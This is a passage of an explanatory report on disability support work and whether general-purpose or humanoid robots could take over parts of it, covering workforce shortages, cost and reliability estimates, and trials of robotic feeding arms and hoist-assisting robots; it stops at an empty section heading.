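# Disability Support Work and General-Purpose Humanoid Robots

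## What do disability support workers do, and which robots could help?

Disability support work is paid help with daily living for a disabled person. The workers are called disability support workers in Australia, direct support professionals in the United States and personal assistants in the United Kingdom. Much of the work happens in people's own homes, in small shared houses and in the neighbourhood. In a single visit, a worker may help someone wash, cook their breakfast, check their medication and go with them to the bus stop. Engineers have built machines for parts of this work since the 1960s, and some people now propose that a general-purpose robot, perhaps a humanoid, could do much more of it.

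### The tasks

Health services divide daily tasks into two groups. Activities of daily living (ADLs) are basic bodily tasks such as washing, dressing, eating, using the toilet and moving from bed to chair. Instrumental activities of daily living (IADLs) involve running a household and handling personal affairs, and include cooking, laundry, shopping and managing money and medication. Support workers help with both. In *Maine's community-based services need support*, Sayer (2026), a nurse and support worker in Maine, mentions medications alongside tooth-brushing and showers for people with complex medical, behavioural and communication needs.

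The two lists leave out much of the job. The definition that the US Congress adopted in 2003 also includes employment, transport, recreation and "habilitation", which means helping a person gain, keep or improve skills. ASPE's *Definitions and Occupational Characteristics of Direct Support Professionals* (2025), a study for the planning office of the US health department, reviewed the literature and interviewed officials in five states to find out how these workers differ from home health aides and personal care aides. Georgia's officials said that aides focus on tasks, while direct support professionals focus on the person and also teach social and practical skills. The study also summarises the fifteen areas of competence that the workers' national alliance expects of them. Only two of the summaries mention bodily care or giving medication. The others cover such things as communication,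 advocacy, crisis prevention, record-keeping and helping someone make and keep friends. The list is a poor guide to how workers spend their time, though, and a worker may spend most of a morning helping someone shower and use the toilet.

The most skilled bodily care is close to nursing. Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for the support of people with permanent and significant disability. The *NDIS Practice Standards* (2022), from the scheme's regulator, the NDIS Commission, cover eight "high intensity" supports: complex bowel care, tube feeding, help for people who have trouble swallowing, ventilators, tracheostomies (breathing openings in the neck), urinary catheters, injections under the skin and complex wounds. The standards are written for competent workers without a health qualification.

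Bowel care shows how much one such task involves, most of it asking, looking and deciding rather than physical handling. The worker reads the person's support plan, confirms that it is current, and asks how much of the task the person wants to do and whether anything needs to change that day. The worker then gathers the equipment, washes their hands, puts on gloves, and checks that the person is ready for such intimate care. Next, the worker helps the person into position and gives the care set out in the plan, such as a suppository, an enema or an abdominal massage. Afterwards the worker compares the stool with a standard chart, records it, makes sure the person is clean and comfortable, and looks for irritated skin. Throughout, the worker must watch for problems, including autonomic dysreflexia, a sudden and dangerous rise in blood pressure that a full bowel can trigger in someone with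 a spinal cord injury.

Skill in supporting one person does not automatically carry over to the next, either. The standards call for training workers in each participant's needs and equipment. They also recommend reviewing a worker's competence every year, and reassessing it if the worker has not given that kind of support for more than three months or the participant's plan has changed.

A lot of support involves no touching. A worker may stand outside the bathroom and tell the person inside what to do next, or wait while someone counts out money at a till. An NDIS Commission (2023) brochure on what workers should be able to do includes carrying out a "positive behaviour support plan" (a written account of what distresses a person and how to respond), following meal and medication plans, and supporting people through trauma or a change in their circumstances. State officials told ASPE that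 workers also learn how each person communicates, which may be with a device, pictures or signs.

### Different disabilities, different help

Someone with a spinal cord injury may be able to direct every step of a morning routine but need another pair of hands to carry it out. Many people with an intellectual disability can hold the sponge and stir the pan themselves, but want a worker to prompt them, teach them, or help them weigh up a choice. A worker who simply does the task for them has partly failed, since the aim is often for the person to do more of it next month.

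People with psychosocial disability, which arises from mental illness, need a different kind of support. They may have difficulty with communication, social contact, housing, work and looking after their physical health, according to *Psychosocial disability support services*, an overview by AIHW, Australia's national health statistics agency. The need is often episodic, so a person may manage alone for weeks and then be unable to leave the house. In 2024–25, the NDIS paid an average of A$88,700 for each participant whose main disability was psychosocial, compared with A$65,800 across the scheme, although the scheme-wide average includes many children.

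These groups overlap, and some people in each of them need help with the bodily tasks. The NDIS guidance on bowel care lists autism, stroke and spinal injury among the conditions that may require it.

The size of each disability group matters when considering which robots could help. The scheme had 782,013 participants at the end of June 2026, and the largest groups among adults were people with autism, intellectual disability and psychosocial disability, according to the *Quarterly Report Q4 2025–26* (2026) from NDIA, the agency that runs the scheme. Spinal cord injury, which may be the first condition people think of when they picture a robot arm, is much rarer. NDIA's earlier *NDIS Quarterly Report* (2025) counted 7,541 people with spinal cord injury among the 853,500 people the agency had accepted by September 2025, or less than 1%, compared with 105,293 with intellectual disability.

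Much of the evidence about care robots comes from elder care, which involves largely the same washing, dressing and lifting as disability support but often in a different setting. A US nursing assistant works in a health or nursing facility under on-site nurses, while a direct support professional may manage a feeding tube or a colostomy bag in someone's home with no supervisor there. Disabled people of working age seldom live in care homes. Only about 500 NDIS participants under 65 were in residential aged care in June 2026. Disabled people may also need support for decades, from childhood on, and want it to get them to a job, a college course or a night out. Evidence that a robot is useful in a care home therefore applies mostly to bodily and household tasks, and much less to teaching skills or going out.

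### The workforce and the shortage

The best recent US figures come from National Core Indicators' *NCI State of the Workforce for IDD 2024 Survey Report* (2025), a survey of agencies that support adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities. The 3,936 agencies that responded, across 26 states and Washington DC, employed 344,179 direct support professionals. The turnover ratio, which is the number of workers who left during the year divided by the number employed on 31 December, averaged 37.1% and ranged from 16.7% in one state to 53.7% in another. Nearly two-thirds of those who left had been in the job for less than a year. But 30.3% of current staff had stayed for three years or more, so a fairly stable group works alongside many people who leave quickly. About one in ten full-time posts was vacant. The median wage was $18.39 an hour.

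It is harder to estimate how many people go without help as a result. In the same survey, 26.6% of agencies said they had turned away new clients, or stopped taking them, during 2024 because they lacked staff. ANCOR, the providers' trade association, reported a far higher figure in *The State of America's Direct Support Workforce Crisis 2025* (2025). Of the 469 providers in its survey, 62% reported turning people away and 88% reported moderate or severe shortages. The two surveys' periods differ by some months, and struggling agencies may be more likely to answer a survey from the body that lobbies for them. The National Core Indicators figure is based on about eight times as many agencies and looks more reliable. Both surveys recorded an improvement on the year before, but it may not last. Skalicky (2026), in *Direct support professionals are key to independent living for many*, reported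 for a Missouri radio station that cuts to Medicaid, the public programme that funds much of this support, could make the shortage worse.

Australia's turnover is lower but still high. National Disability Services' *NDS Workforce Census report 2025* (2025) put it at 26% a year for casual staff and 16% for permanent staff, and found that permanent full-time jobs had fallen from 30% to 21% of roles. Nobody seems to have a separate count of disability support workers. Australian employment figures put "aged and disabled carers" in one occupation, and Mondaq, a business and legal commentary site, quotes a figure of 376,300 people for it. The United States has no separate occupational code for direct support professionals, and its main wage survey groups them with home health and personal care aides.

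### The machines

A father in Maryland described the shortage of support workers in *Revolutionizing the Direct Support Professional Landscape* (Jorgensen, 2023). He wrote that he had offered $25 an hour for someone to support his son, and had lost count of the applicants who never came to their interviews. He expected to see humanoid robots replace direct support professionals within his lifetime.

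Humanoids are the newest entry in a fairly long line. A short history on the page of the *Enhancing Independence with Physical Caregiving Robots Workshop*, a meeting of researchers, disabled people and carers, begins in the 1960s with a robotic arm that moved a man's paralysed arm so that he could feed himself. A guide robot for blind people followed in the 1970s, and in the 1980s a table-mounted feeding machine that researchers tried out in homes. Feeding machines and wheelchair-mounted arms have since become commercial products. The main kinds of machine today are these:

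| Machine | What it is | Range of tasks | Human form? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task device | A machine for one kind of help, such as a feeding arm, a stairlift or a hoist that lifts a person in a sling | One | No |
| Wheelchair-mounted arm | A robotic arm on a powered wheelchair, which the user steers to pick up a cup or press a lift button | Several, within reach of the chair | No |
| Mobile manipulator | A wheeled base with one or more arms, able to fetch, carry and wipe | Many, in principle | No |
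| Humanoid | A robot of roughly human size with a head and two arms, on legs or on wheels | Many, in principle | Yes |
| Social robot | A robot that talks, reminds, prompts or keeps company and does no physical work | Few, all by conversation or gesture | Sometimes |

Researchers mainly distinguish social robots from all others. *Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak, 2024) reviewed 87 papers on robots that help by moving people or things. Most of the work was aimed at people with motor impairments, people who are blind or have low vision, and older people. Research on social robots has concentrated on autism, dementia and old age. Much of the research on physical help covers getting around, eating and housework. Dressing, bathing and managing medication have received little attention relative to the number of people who need help with them. None of the 87 papers dealt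 with using the toilet or getting out of bed, which the reviewers thought might require special hardware. Half of the papers involved no disabled participants.

Nanavati and colleagues give the humanoid as an example of a mobile manipulator, which is fair in engineering terms because humanoids can move about and handle objects. But using "mobile manipulator" only for machines without a human shape helps distinguish generality from human form, since people easily confuse the two.

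A robot can do many different jobs without having a humanlike appearance or body layout, and the reverse is also true. In the 1980s, researchers built robotic worktables that looked like furniture, at which a disabled person could eat, pick up a telephone and brush their teeth. SoftBank's Pepper has a head, a face, two arms and hands with fingers, but its makers designed it to talk and gesture. Someone might have good reasons to want a general-purpose robot but no interest in a humanoid one, or might find a human shape welcome or disturbing regardless of what the robot can do.

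A robot's generality also depends on its software. Two robots with identical bodies can do very different ranges of work if one has software for a single job and the other has software for fifty. In current robots, much of that software is a robot policy, a learned program that turns what the robot senses into movements. Many times a second, the policy takes in camera images, joint positions and often an instruction in ordinary words, such as "put the cup in the sink", and outputs the next small motion of the arms. Engineers train the policy on examples, often recordings of people guiding a robot through the task, instead of writing out the motions by hand. They then test how well it works with cups and sinks that were not in the recordings.

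The alternative is teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot. That person may be the user. *Independence in the Home*, a 2024 study by Akhil Padmanabha and colleagues cited on the workshop's page, describes a wearable control that someone with quadriplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) used to operate a mobile manipulator. The operator may instead be a paid worker in another building, watching through the robot's cameras. That is very different for the user, who no longer controls the arms and has a stranger seeing into the bedroom. It also still takes up a worker's time. Many systems mix the methods, so that a policy does the routine motions and a person takes over when it gets stuck. The robot looks the same either way, so anyone watching a video of a humanoid loading a dishwasher needs to find out which method was used.

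## Why might one general-purpose robot suit this work better than many devices?

The case for a general-purpose robot starts with the variety of support work. Engineers usually automate one task at a time, but a support worker does so many different tasks that a disabled person might need many separate machines to manage even one morning without the worker. This argument rests on five premises, some much stronger than others.

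### The argument from task variety

Many support tasks come up too rarely to justify buying a machine for each one. Suppose a device costs $2,000 and saves a worker five minutes twice a week. At $25 an hour, it saves about $4 a week, so it takes nine years to pay for itself. *A Quantitative Analysis of Activities of Daily Living* (Petrich, Jin and colleagues, 2021) used sensor and video recordings of able-bodied adults to work out how often people do everyday tasks. The adults opened a door, cupboard or drawer 94 times a day and washed their hands about five times. In the kitchen, they picked something up 88 times an hour but flipped food in a pan only twice. A machine that only flipped food would not be worth buying. But flipping food is mostly reaching, gripping and turning, and a robot arm that can do those things can do many other tasks too. Probably the best reason to want a general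 machine is that these rare tasks are made up of common motions.

Disabled people's own wishes also support the case for one general-purpose robot. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) describes a wheeled robot called Stretch, which the user steers with electrical signals from their muscles. The test tasks included putting a lid on a cup, wiping a surface and fetching an energy drink from another room, and the robot also held the user's iPad at the right height. It is hard to imagine a separate product for each of those. The case is much weaker for frequent tasks such as eating, where a dedicated machine may be worthwhile, and some frequent tasks need no robot at all. For example, Petrich and colleagues suggest hands-free controls for using a phone or other gadget, which was the second most frequent task in their data, after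 opening doors.

A second premise is that the tasks run into one another, so pricing them one by one is misleading. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining tasks, redefining work*, model production as a sequence of steps in which AI takes over unbroken runs, or "chains", so giving each step to whoever does it best can be a mistake. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) concludes that anyone who scores tasks separately will misjudge which jobs machines can take over. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, assume instead that task qualities multiply, so one badly done task spoils the whole. When a machine takes one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better, and it may be best to automate several tasks together or none.

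*Workflows and Automation* adds that doing one task often makes a worker better at related ones, so automating the first few tasks in a cluster may add little or nothing to output, because the worker keeps doing them anyway. This fits support work rather well, since a support worker who serves breakfast may notice that someone is coughing as they swallow, which matters when it is time for their tablets. None of these models uses data from care, though, so while they give reasons to expect task-by-task automation to disappoint, they don't show by how much in someone's home.

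Homes are also built for human bodies, with stairs, door handles and high shelves. The robotics professor Bram Vanderborght owns a robot vacuum cleaner that cannot get upstairs by itself and misses any room whose door he forgets to open. A robot with legs and hands might be able to climb the stairs and open the doors. But a wheelchair user's home often has level floors and wide doorways already, and a wheeled robot can usually go where the wheelchair goes. Legs would be more useful in the ordinary houses where many people with intellectual or psychosocial disabilities live, and those people tend to need less lifting and more prompting.

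Each extra device also takes up limited space and attention, because someone has to store, charge and clean it, and new workers have to learn to use it. *CART-MPC* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that ceiling lifts are expensive and require permanent changes to the building, while hoists on wheels cost less but are cumbersome and slow to use. One robot could replace some of these devices, but it might demand more attention for each task than a simpler device would. The wheelchair-mounted arms that Petrich and colleagues describe have a joystick that controls only two or three directions of movement at a time, so the user must keep switching modes, which is tedious and tiring. A feeding machine with one button is easier to use. Robots that follow spoken instructions should reduce this difference in effort, provided they understand the speaker.

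The last premise is that improvements carry over from one task to another. Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Into My Arms*, after training a humanoid called AIREC to carry a mannequin from a bed to a wheelchair. They write that better sensing and control on one mobile platform could help with many care tasks, so engineers need not start again for each. Their work supports a modest version of this claim. They used the same training method to teach the robot to put a large ball in a box, but they trained each task separately, so the finished skill did not carry over. For each new task, a designer must choose reference points on the robot and the object and sketch a rough path for the object to follow. Even so, a reusable method is valuable if the alternative is to record hours of human demonstrations for every object and room.

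### One morning visit

In a hypothetical 60-minute morning visit, a support worker spends 15 minutes helping the person out of bed, 10 on the toilet, 15 on washing, 10 on dressing, 5 on breakfast and 5 on medication. A machine that prepares and serves breakfast would save 5 minutes, or about 8% of the visit. The worker would still have to travel to the house, and an agency that pays by the hour or half-hour may save nothing.

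When in the hour the time is saved also matters. Breakfast and medication come last, so someone who could manage both with machines could send the worker home after 50 minutes. A machine that handled only toileting would free ten minutes in the middle of the visit, and the worker would probably spend them waiting in the hallway. Demirer and colleagues make the same point about unbroken runs of steps.

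Minutes are an incomplete measure, however. A worker with five spare minutes can wash someone less hurriedly, which is the effect Gans and Goldfarb describe. A person with a breakfast machine can also eat at eleven instead of whenever the worker is there. Petrich and colleagues make a similar point about wheelchair-mounted arms. People who live independently often get help only in the morning and evening, so someone who drops something important after breakfast may have to wait until evening for someone to pick it up.

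The example also shows a problem for a general-purpose robot. Suppose a robot can do five of the six tasks but cannot get the person out of bed. It saves up to 45 minutes of labour, but someone still has to visit at the start, because most of the other tasks have to wait until the person is up.

If engineers have an 80% chance of making a robot good enough at each of the six tasks, and those chances are independent, the chance that it can do all six is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. The most likely outcome, at 39%, is a robot that can do exactly five. For a 50% chance of replacing the whole visit, the chance for each task would have to be about 89%. These are only the chances that a robot can learn the tasks, and it would also have to do them safely every morning.

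Independence is probably too pessimistic an assumption for a single robot. Better hands and a better robot policy would help with both washing and dressing, so a robot that succeeds at one task should tend to succeed at others. If it always succeeded or failed at all six together, the chance of completing all six would be 80%. The true chance is likely to be between that and the figure for independence, depending on how much improvements at one task carry over to the others. Getting out of bed and using the toilet also involve moving a person's weight, and learning a task like buttering toast does not make a robot stronger. Those two tasks take 25 of the 60 minutes.

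With separate devices, the chance that every task succeeds still depends on multiplying the chances for each task, and there is less reason to expect the devices to succeed at the same time. So the example doesn't favor separate devices if the aim is to eliminate the visit. It does suggest that visits will become shorter well before they become unnecessary.

### When something breaks

Relying on one machine for everything means that its breakdowns take everything away at once. Compare eight devices, each of which does one task and works on 98% of days, with one robot that does all eight tasks and also works on 98% of days. On average the person loses the same amount either way: 0.16 tasks a day, or about 58 over a year. The pattern is quite different:

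| | Eight devices | One robot |
|---|---|---|
| Days a year with something out of order | About 54 | About 7 |
| Days a year with two or more tasks lost | About 4 | About 7 |
| Days a year with all eight tasks lost | Practically none | About 7 |

The figures for the devices assume that their faults are independent, which would not hold in a power cut.

Which pattern is worse depends on what backup the person has. Someone who lives alone and cannot get out of bed, reach the toilet or eat is in danger, and seven such days a year are far too many without someone to call. If a worker can come, and an emergency visit costs the same for one task as for eight, backing up the robot could cost less, because it needs seven call-outs a year while the devices could need as many as 54. The devices would need fewer if the person can put up with some of the faults for a day. For example, a relative may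 not mind making a sandwich when the feeding arm is out of order.

A provider that runs several houses could keep one spare robot to cover any task, but would need eight spare single-purpose devices to cover the same tasks. If a house had two robots and their faults were independent, both would be out of action on about one day in seven years. A bad software update could still stop both at once.

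Repairs may be the bigger worry, because a robot's seven bad days could come in a row. Lemaignan, Moon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Responsible Humanoids* that most humanoids are closed, proprietary designs, and that even a minor fault may mean paying the manufacturer to fix it.

### What it would cost

Humanoids have become cheap enough that one can cost less than a wheelchair-mounted arm. Lemaignan and colleagues put the price of the G1, from the Chinese company Unitree, at $16,000. Sandoval (2026), in *Humanoid home robots are on the market*, gives US$20,000 for Neo, from the Norwegian-American company 1X. Petrich and colleagues put wheelchair-mounted arms at $20,000 to $35,000 in 2021, and *Improving the performance of AI-powered Affordable Robotics for Assistive Tasks* (2025) gives a range of $20,000 to $400,000 for existing robotic systems. The two are not substitutes, though.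 1X promotes Neo for chores such as folding laundry and loading the dishwasher, and one of its employees takes over remotely when a task is difficult.

The time needed to recoup $20,000 depends almost entirely on how much of the visit the robot can take over. The next table is based on the morning visit, once a day, at the $25 an hour Jorgensen offered for his son's support.

| What the robot takes over | Minutes saved a day | Years to recover $20,000 |
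|---|---|---|
| Breakfast | 5 | 26 |
| Breakfast and medication | 10 | 13 |
| Everything except getting out of bed | 45 | 2.9 |
| The whole visit | 60 | 2.2 |

No current humanoid is likely to last 26 years. The calculation leaves out repairs, electricity and any remote operator, which would weaken the case for the robot, as well as the agency's overheads and the worker's travel, which would strengthen it. It also assumes that the payer can stop paying for the minutes saved.

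Hiring a robot by the hour looks less attractive. Live Science's *Have your say* mentions humanoid cleaners at $30 an hour and a San Francisco start-up, Tau Robotics, whose robots vacuum and wipe down counters. Euronews' *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (2026) gives a price of €26 an hour in its headline. The median American support worker earns $18.39 an hour and can do much more. Agencies charge more than they pay their workers, which narrows the gap, but robot cleaning is still not a bargain at these prices.

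Some older evidence of savings comes from a robot that was fairly general but not humanoid. Petrich and colleagues describe a four-year study of people in care homes who used a robotic arm. Nursing help fell from 3.7 to 2.8 hours a day, a drop of about 24%, although the paper's figure is 40%. They value the saving at about $20,000 a year, or roughly $61 for each hour saved, which is far more than a support worker is paid. At $25 an hour, the saving would be about $8,200 a year, and a $30,000 arm would take nearly four years to pay for itself. Half of the users were able to move out of assisted living and a quarter got jobs, which probably mattered more to them than the nursing hours.

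Assistive robots in published studies took 40 to 90 seconds to make a reach that takes a person a second or two, and Petrich and colleagues estimated that half an hour of cooking and eating would stretch to two hours. A slow robot may be good enough for doing laundry overnight, but few people would want to spend four hours getting up.

### From "general" to "humanoid"

Of the five premises, only the one about homes has much to do with a robot's shape. Lemaignan and colleagues suggest why people confuse generality with human form. Roboticists used the word "humanoid" to describe a robot's form, but after technical advances, media coverage and companies' storytelling, it now also carries the promise of a robot that is generally useful. The researchers list three arguments people give for building humanoids and question the reasoning behind them.

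One argument is that a human-like form is the most efficient for human jobs in human workplaces. Lemaignan and colleagues reply that a two-legged robot uses a lot of power just to stay upright, and that wheeled and fixed machines are far more efficient. A two-legged robot can also fall over, a danger that existing safety standards do not properly cover. Neo weighs 30 kilograms, which is light for a humanoid but still heavy if it falls on someone in a wheelchair. Humanoids have few established jobs so far. Lemaignan and colleagues give the example of moving bins, a job for which Agility Robotics builds a robot.

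The University of Edinburgh's *Challenges facing the next generation of legged robots*, a summary of a paper in *Science Robotics*, reports that legged robots are getting better at moving through homes and other cluttered places where wheels have long failed. Cost, robustness and reliability remain obstacles. The summary also covers four-legged robots, so it doesn't support a human shape in particular. AIREC, the humanoid that carried the mannequin, moves on a base instead of walking.

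Robots without a human shape can also be general-purpose. This contradicts part of another argument for humanoids, which is that only they are general-purpose and that they can do everything people do. Stretch has one arm and no face, and people with quadriplegia have used it for quite different jobs around the house. *Beyond Cybathlon* (2026) uses a four-legged robot to give general help to people with limited mobility. The paper also criticises Stretch for the physical limits of its design, so shape clearly affects what a robot can do. A second arm would probably help with pulling up trousers, for example, but an engineer can put two arms on a wheeled base without adding legs or a head. A human shape also does not give a robot human abilities. Lemaignan and colleagues judge that robots' handling of objects lags well behind their walking and jumping.

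The remaining argument is that humanoids are a form of "physical AI" that will open the next stage of a global AI race. This may persuade an investor or a government, but it gives a disabled person no particular reason to want one. A more relevant version is that human-shaped robots can learn more easily from recordings of people because their arms and hands match. This may be partly true, but Miller and colleagues trained their robot by trial and error in simulation, without human demonstrations. They see it as an advantage that a robot doesn't have to copy human carers, whose technique has to protect their own backs.

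Lemaignan and colleagues accept that a human-like form helps in robots for autistic children, but this benefit has little to do with lifting or cooking.

Even if humanoids could do all this work, that would not mean they should come first. The roboticist Aude Billard asked in the title of a 2026 article in *Science*, "Should humanoid robots in every household really be a top priority?" Miller and colleagues cite her article in arguing that physical care is a more urgent use of robots than the household automation that now gets most of the attention. A humanoid that folds laundry and loads a dishwasher would be welcome in many homes, but a support worker would still have to do at least 50 minutes of the morning visit.

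### Why not use a hoist?

Hoists already lift people from beds, and Miller and colleagues ask why anyone should train a humanoid to do the same. They answer that a humanoid is "one attractive path alongside specialised devices", for two reasons. Engineers can reuse sensing and control across many care tasks. A robot that moves freely could also, in principle, go with a person to places a hoist cannot, such as rough ground or an airliner.

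The paper makes a rather weak case for lifting people with a humanoid. Its care experiments cover only lifting, which a hoist already does, and they used a mannequin far lighter than most adults. The benefits for other tasks are still predictions. Travel is an attractive example, but a robot without legs would struggle on rough ground.

A hoist does only part of the job, so it doesn't help a person who has nobody to operate it. Someone has to get the sling under the person, hook its straps to the bar, steer the hoist and guide the person into the chair. Miller and colleagues note that care staff still lift people by hand, despite knowing the risks, because they are short of colleagues and time.

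That suggests a mixed option, in which a general robot does the fiddly parts and the hoist carries the weight. Ye and colleagues have built an early version. They mounted a robotic arm on a powered wheelchair. An arm that can lift 5 kilograms cannot lift a 90-kilogram person, but it can handle a strap. They also added motorised wheels and cameras to an ordinary hoist, and a motor to turn the bar the sling hangs from.

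The arm and the bar take turns. At each turn, the program tries several possible movements in a learned model of how the strap bends, then picks the one that should bring the strap closest to being fastened. Ye and colleagues measure this closeness with the linking number, a quantity from knot theory that expresses how far one curve winds around another. The number rises from about 0 to 1 as the strap goes round the hook.

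In simulation, the system fastened all four straps in 78% of trials, with up to three tries at each strap. When the arm worked alone and the bar was passive or fixed, it succeeded in 62% to 64%. With a real hoist and a manikin, the system fastened a single strap in 62% of 50 trials, starting with the strap already in the gripper. In simulation, one try at one strap succeeded 82% of the time, so three independent tries at each strap should have fastened all four about 98% of the time, rather than 78%. The gap suggests that whatever makes one try fail tends to make the next fail too. Single-strap success was also lower with an unfamiliar material, at 48% with one of the other sling fabrics compared with 88% with the fabric used in training.

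The mixed option is still far from a working morning routine. The robot does not yet put the sling under the person, and Ye and colleagues assume that the person lies still. Ordinary hoists and wheelchairs cannot take commands from a robot until someone modifies them. The routine also needs both machines to work, so if the hoist and the robot are each available on 98% of days, both are available on only 96%.

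Having the robot operate a hoist looks more sensible than having it carry everyone. The robot can then be smaller and weaker, which makes it cheaper and less dangerous to stand next to, and it can still fetch, wipe and cook. Many homes already have a hoist. If the robot breaks down, a worker or relative can attach the straps by hand and get the person out of bed as they do now.

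## What can single-task devices and simpler assistive robots already do?

A humanoid would have to compete with machines that already do parts of a support worker's job. Feeding arms can feed a disabled person a whole meal at home, usually with somebody nearby to set up the arm and fix problems. Wheelchair-mounted arms and mobile robots can fetch objects, pour drinks and open doors, mostly with the user controlling them. Hoists lift people every day. Robots that dress or wash people are much less developed.

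### Feeding arms on the market

Only two feeding arms, Obi and Neater Eater, are still on sale. Both stand on the table and repeat set movements between the food and the user's mouth, without detecting either. Obi costs about $8,625 and Neater Eater about $6,500, according to *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* by Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues. Several other feeding arms are no longer sold, perhaps because their fixed movements missed food, dropped it or made users strain their necks.

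A limited machine can still be worth having. In *FEAST*, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) interviewed someone who had relied on a Winsford feeder, a discontinued model, for over 20 years, until their second one broke. Some improvements may not need a new robot. *Kiri-Spoon* (2025) describes a soft utensil that changes shape to hold food. Four residents of The Virginia Home tried it on an ordinary Obi.

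### How a robot delivers a bite

Research systems add cameras and force sensors to a general-purpose arm, which raises the price to around $50,000. The system from Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues at the University of Washington attaches to a wheelchair or a hospital table, and the user controls it through a web app on their own phone or tablet.

The user taps a piece of food in a live picture of the plate. An image program proposes three outlines of the piece, and the user picks the best one. Another program then chooses one of seven fork movements, each with an approach, a stab and a lift. It chooses based on the food's appearance, because a movement that works on broccoli may push a piece of tofu off the plate, and it adjusts its choices based on results from earlier attempts.

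Once food is on the fork, the arm moves to where its camera can see the user's face. It locates the mouth, moves towards it in a straight line and stops just short, so the user can lean forward and take the bite. Near the face, the arm stops if it meets more than one newton of force, roughly the weight of a small apple. A separate safety program checks the sensors and the emergency stop 60 times a second.

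People with very little neck movement can't lean forward to take a bite, so a feeding robot has to put the food inside their mouth. It must track the mouth closely and give way when the person moves. A Cornell University team tested such a system with 13 care recipients at a laboratory, a New York medical centre and a home in Connecticut, and the participants found it comfortable and safe, according to Advanced Science News' *Using machine learning robotic feeding system empowers users with mobility issues*.

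### Robot-fed meals outside the laboratory

Six people with motor impairments each used the Washington arm to eat a meal of their choice in a campus cafeteria, an office or a conference room. The fork picked up food on 137 of 182 tries (75%), ranging from 65% to 88% between users. Delivery was much more reliable, with the arm stopping where the user could eat the bite every time for five people and 94% of the time for the sixth.

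A missed stab mostly just slows the meal. At a 75% success rate, a meal of 30 bites takes about 40 stabs. The median time per bite ranged from one minute to nearly two and a half minutes, depending on the user, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities.

Researchers had to intervene 24 times in the six meals, or about once every six bites, to move plates, straighten the fork or restart software. Users solved another 47 problems themselves through the app, but 22 of those were solved by one man, whose phone kept showing pop-ups over the app. The other users solved just over half of their problems themselves.

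Jonathan Ko, who is paralysed from the neck down and works his phone with a mouth joystick, then took the arm home. The University of Washington's *Assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025) reports that he used it for ten meals over five days. Without Ko steering, the arm picked up at least 80% of the bites in five of the meals and delivered at least 80% in six. Earlier research had suggested that 80% success in picking up food is enough for practical use. Ko steered the arm for some or all of the movement on the remaining bites.

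Ko's home was harder for the robot than the campus. Reflections from his forehead confused the face detector, so a caregiver put a cap on him. In some light the detector was so unreliable that he didn't want the arm to approach his eyes by itself. He found a resting position from which turning a single joint brought the fork to his mouth, so he could control the movement with one button.

With the robot, Ko ate in front of the television, had dinner with a caregiver, and fed himself while a caregiver did the laundry. He couldn't eat while working, because he types by dictation and the robot took too much of his attention. An occupational therapist judged that he had gone from "dependent" at meals to needing "supervision". This change benefits him more than it benefits whoever pays for his care, because a caregiver still has to be within reach.

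Jenamani and colleagues ran a comparable trial in January 2025 in the homes of two people. Aimee Whitneck, who has multiple sclerosis, can lean towards the fork. Benjamin Howe, who has a spinal cord injury, needs the food placed inside his mouth. The team's robot arm can swap tools, so it also offers a drink through a straw and holds a wipe beside the mouth for the user to wipe against.

The robot served six meals. In those that included solid food, it picked up an average of 89% of bites and delivered 93%. Both users finished their plates or ate until they were full. The researchers intervened 18 times, mostly for reasons that had little to do with feeding skill. Seven interventions came from a network fault that blocked the app's commands, and four from a damaged marker on a mug handle, which the robot's camera needed to find the mug. Only two involved the robot's movements. This is encouraging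 because engineers can probably fix a network fault sooner than they can teach a robot to handle every food, but either problem would leave a user who lives alone stuck.

The users could change the robot's behaviour by typing or speaking ordinary sentences, which a large language model turned into new settings. When Whitneck asked to end each sip by pressing a button, the model mistakenly applied the change to the fork and the wipe as well. She found the mistake by questioning the system and corrected it. How much of a meal people want the robot to control depends partly on whether they are eating with others.

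In both home trials, someone else cooked, cut up the food, set up the arm and stayed to watch. Ko expected caregivers to feed him by hand if the setup took too long, and one confirmed that they did so when he was in a hurry. A person who has trouble swallowing may need a worker at the table anyway. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) lists cost, complexity and limited adaptability as the remaining barriers, which fits these trials.

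### Feeding and cooking around other people

Most feeding systems also need someone to adjust them for each new room. *Embodiment Meets Environment* (Wu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes software meant to remove that step by identifying what is risky or annoying in a particular scene. The software builds a three-dimensional map of the room, the people in it and the robot, including any tool the robot is holding. Fixed rules cover dangers such as collisions, and a language model adds rules of courtesy, such as not blocking the view of the television.

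The software turns each rule into a number, h, that must not fall below zero. For a rule about keeping away from a person, it is

h = distance to the person − minimum distance.

A filter then limits how fast h can shrink, and the limit tightens as h approaches zero. Suppose the arm must stay at least 10 centimetres from the person, and h may shrink by at most its current value each second. When the arm is 50 centimetres away, h is 40 centimetres, so the arm may approach at up to 40 centimetres a second, but at 15 centimetres away the limit is 5 centimetres a second. The filter changes the robot's intended movement only as much as the rules require, so the robot can reuse one feeding skill in many rooms.

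Wu and colleagues tested the software in 130 simulated homes, 30 of them with equipment such as hospital beds and hoists. With one model of arm, the robot kept every rule 96% of the time when feeding someone who was watching television and 90% when feeding someone in company. When preparing food, it did so 92% of the time near the care recipient and 83% with a caregiver also in the kitchen. The figure fell to 75% for washing someone in a bath chair and 66% for washing someone in bed. A robot without the added rules complied with all of them only 31% to 46% of the time. These figures are not accident rates, because a broken rule might mean a blocked view rather than a collision.

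The software also worked on five different arms, though less well on the smaller ones. This supports the idea that software can make a robot more general without changing its shape. The evidence from real robots is much more limited. Five people aged 20 to 26 took part in each scenario and rated how safe and appropriate the robot seemed. For the kitchen scenario, the researchers trained an existing general-purpose robot policy on 300 demonstrations of cutting and peeling. When a person came close, the arm turned the knife blade away and moved back. Participants liked this, but it works only if the cameras detect the person.

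### Wheelchair-mounted arms

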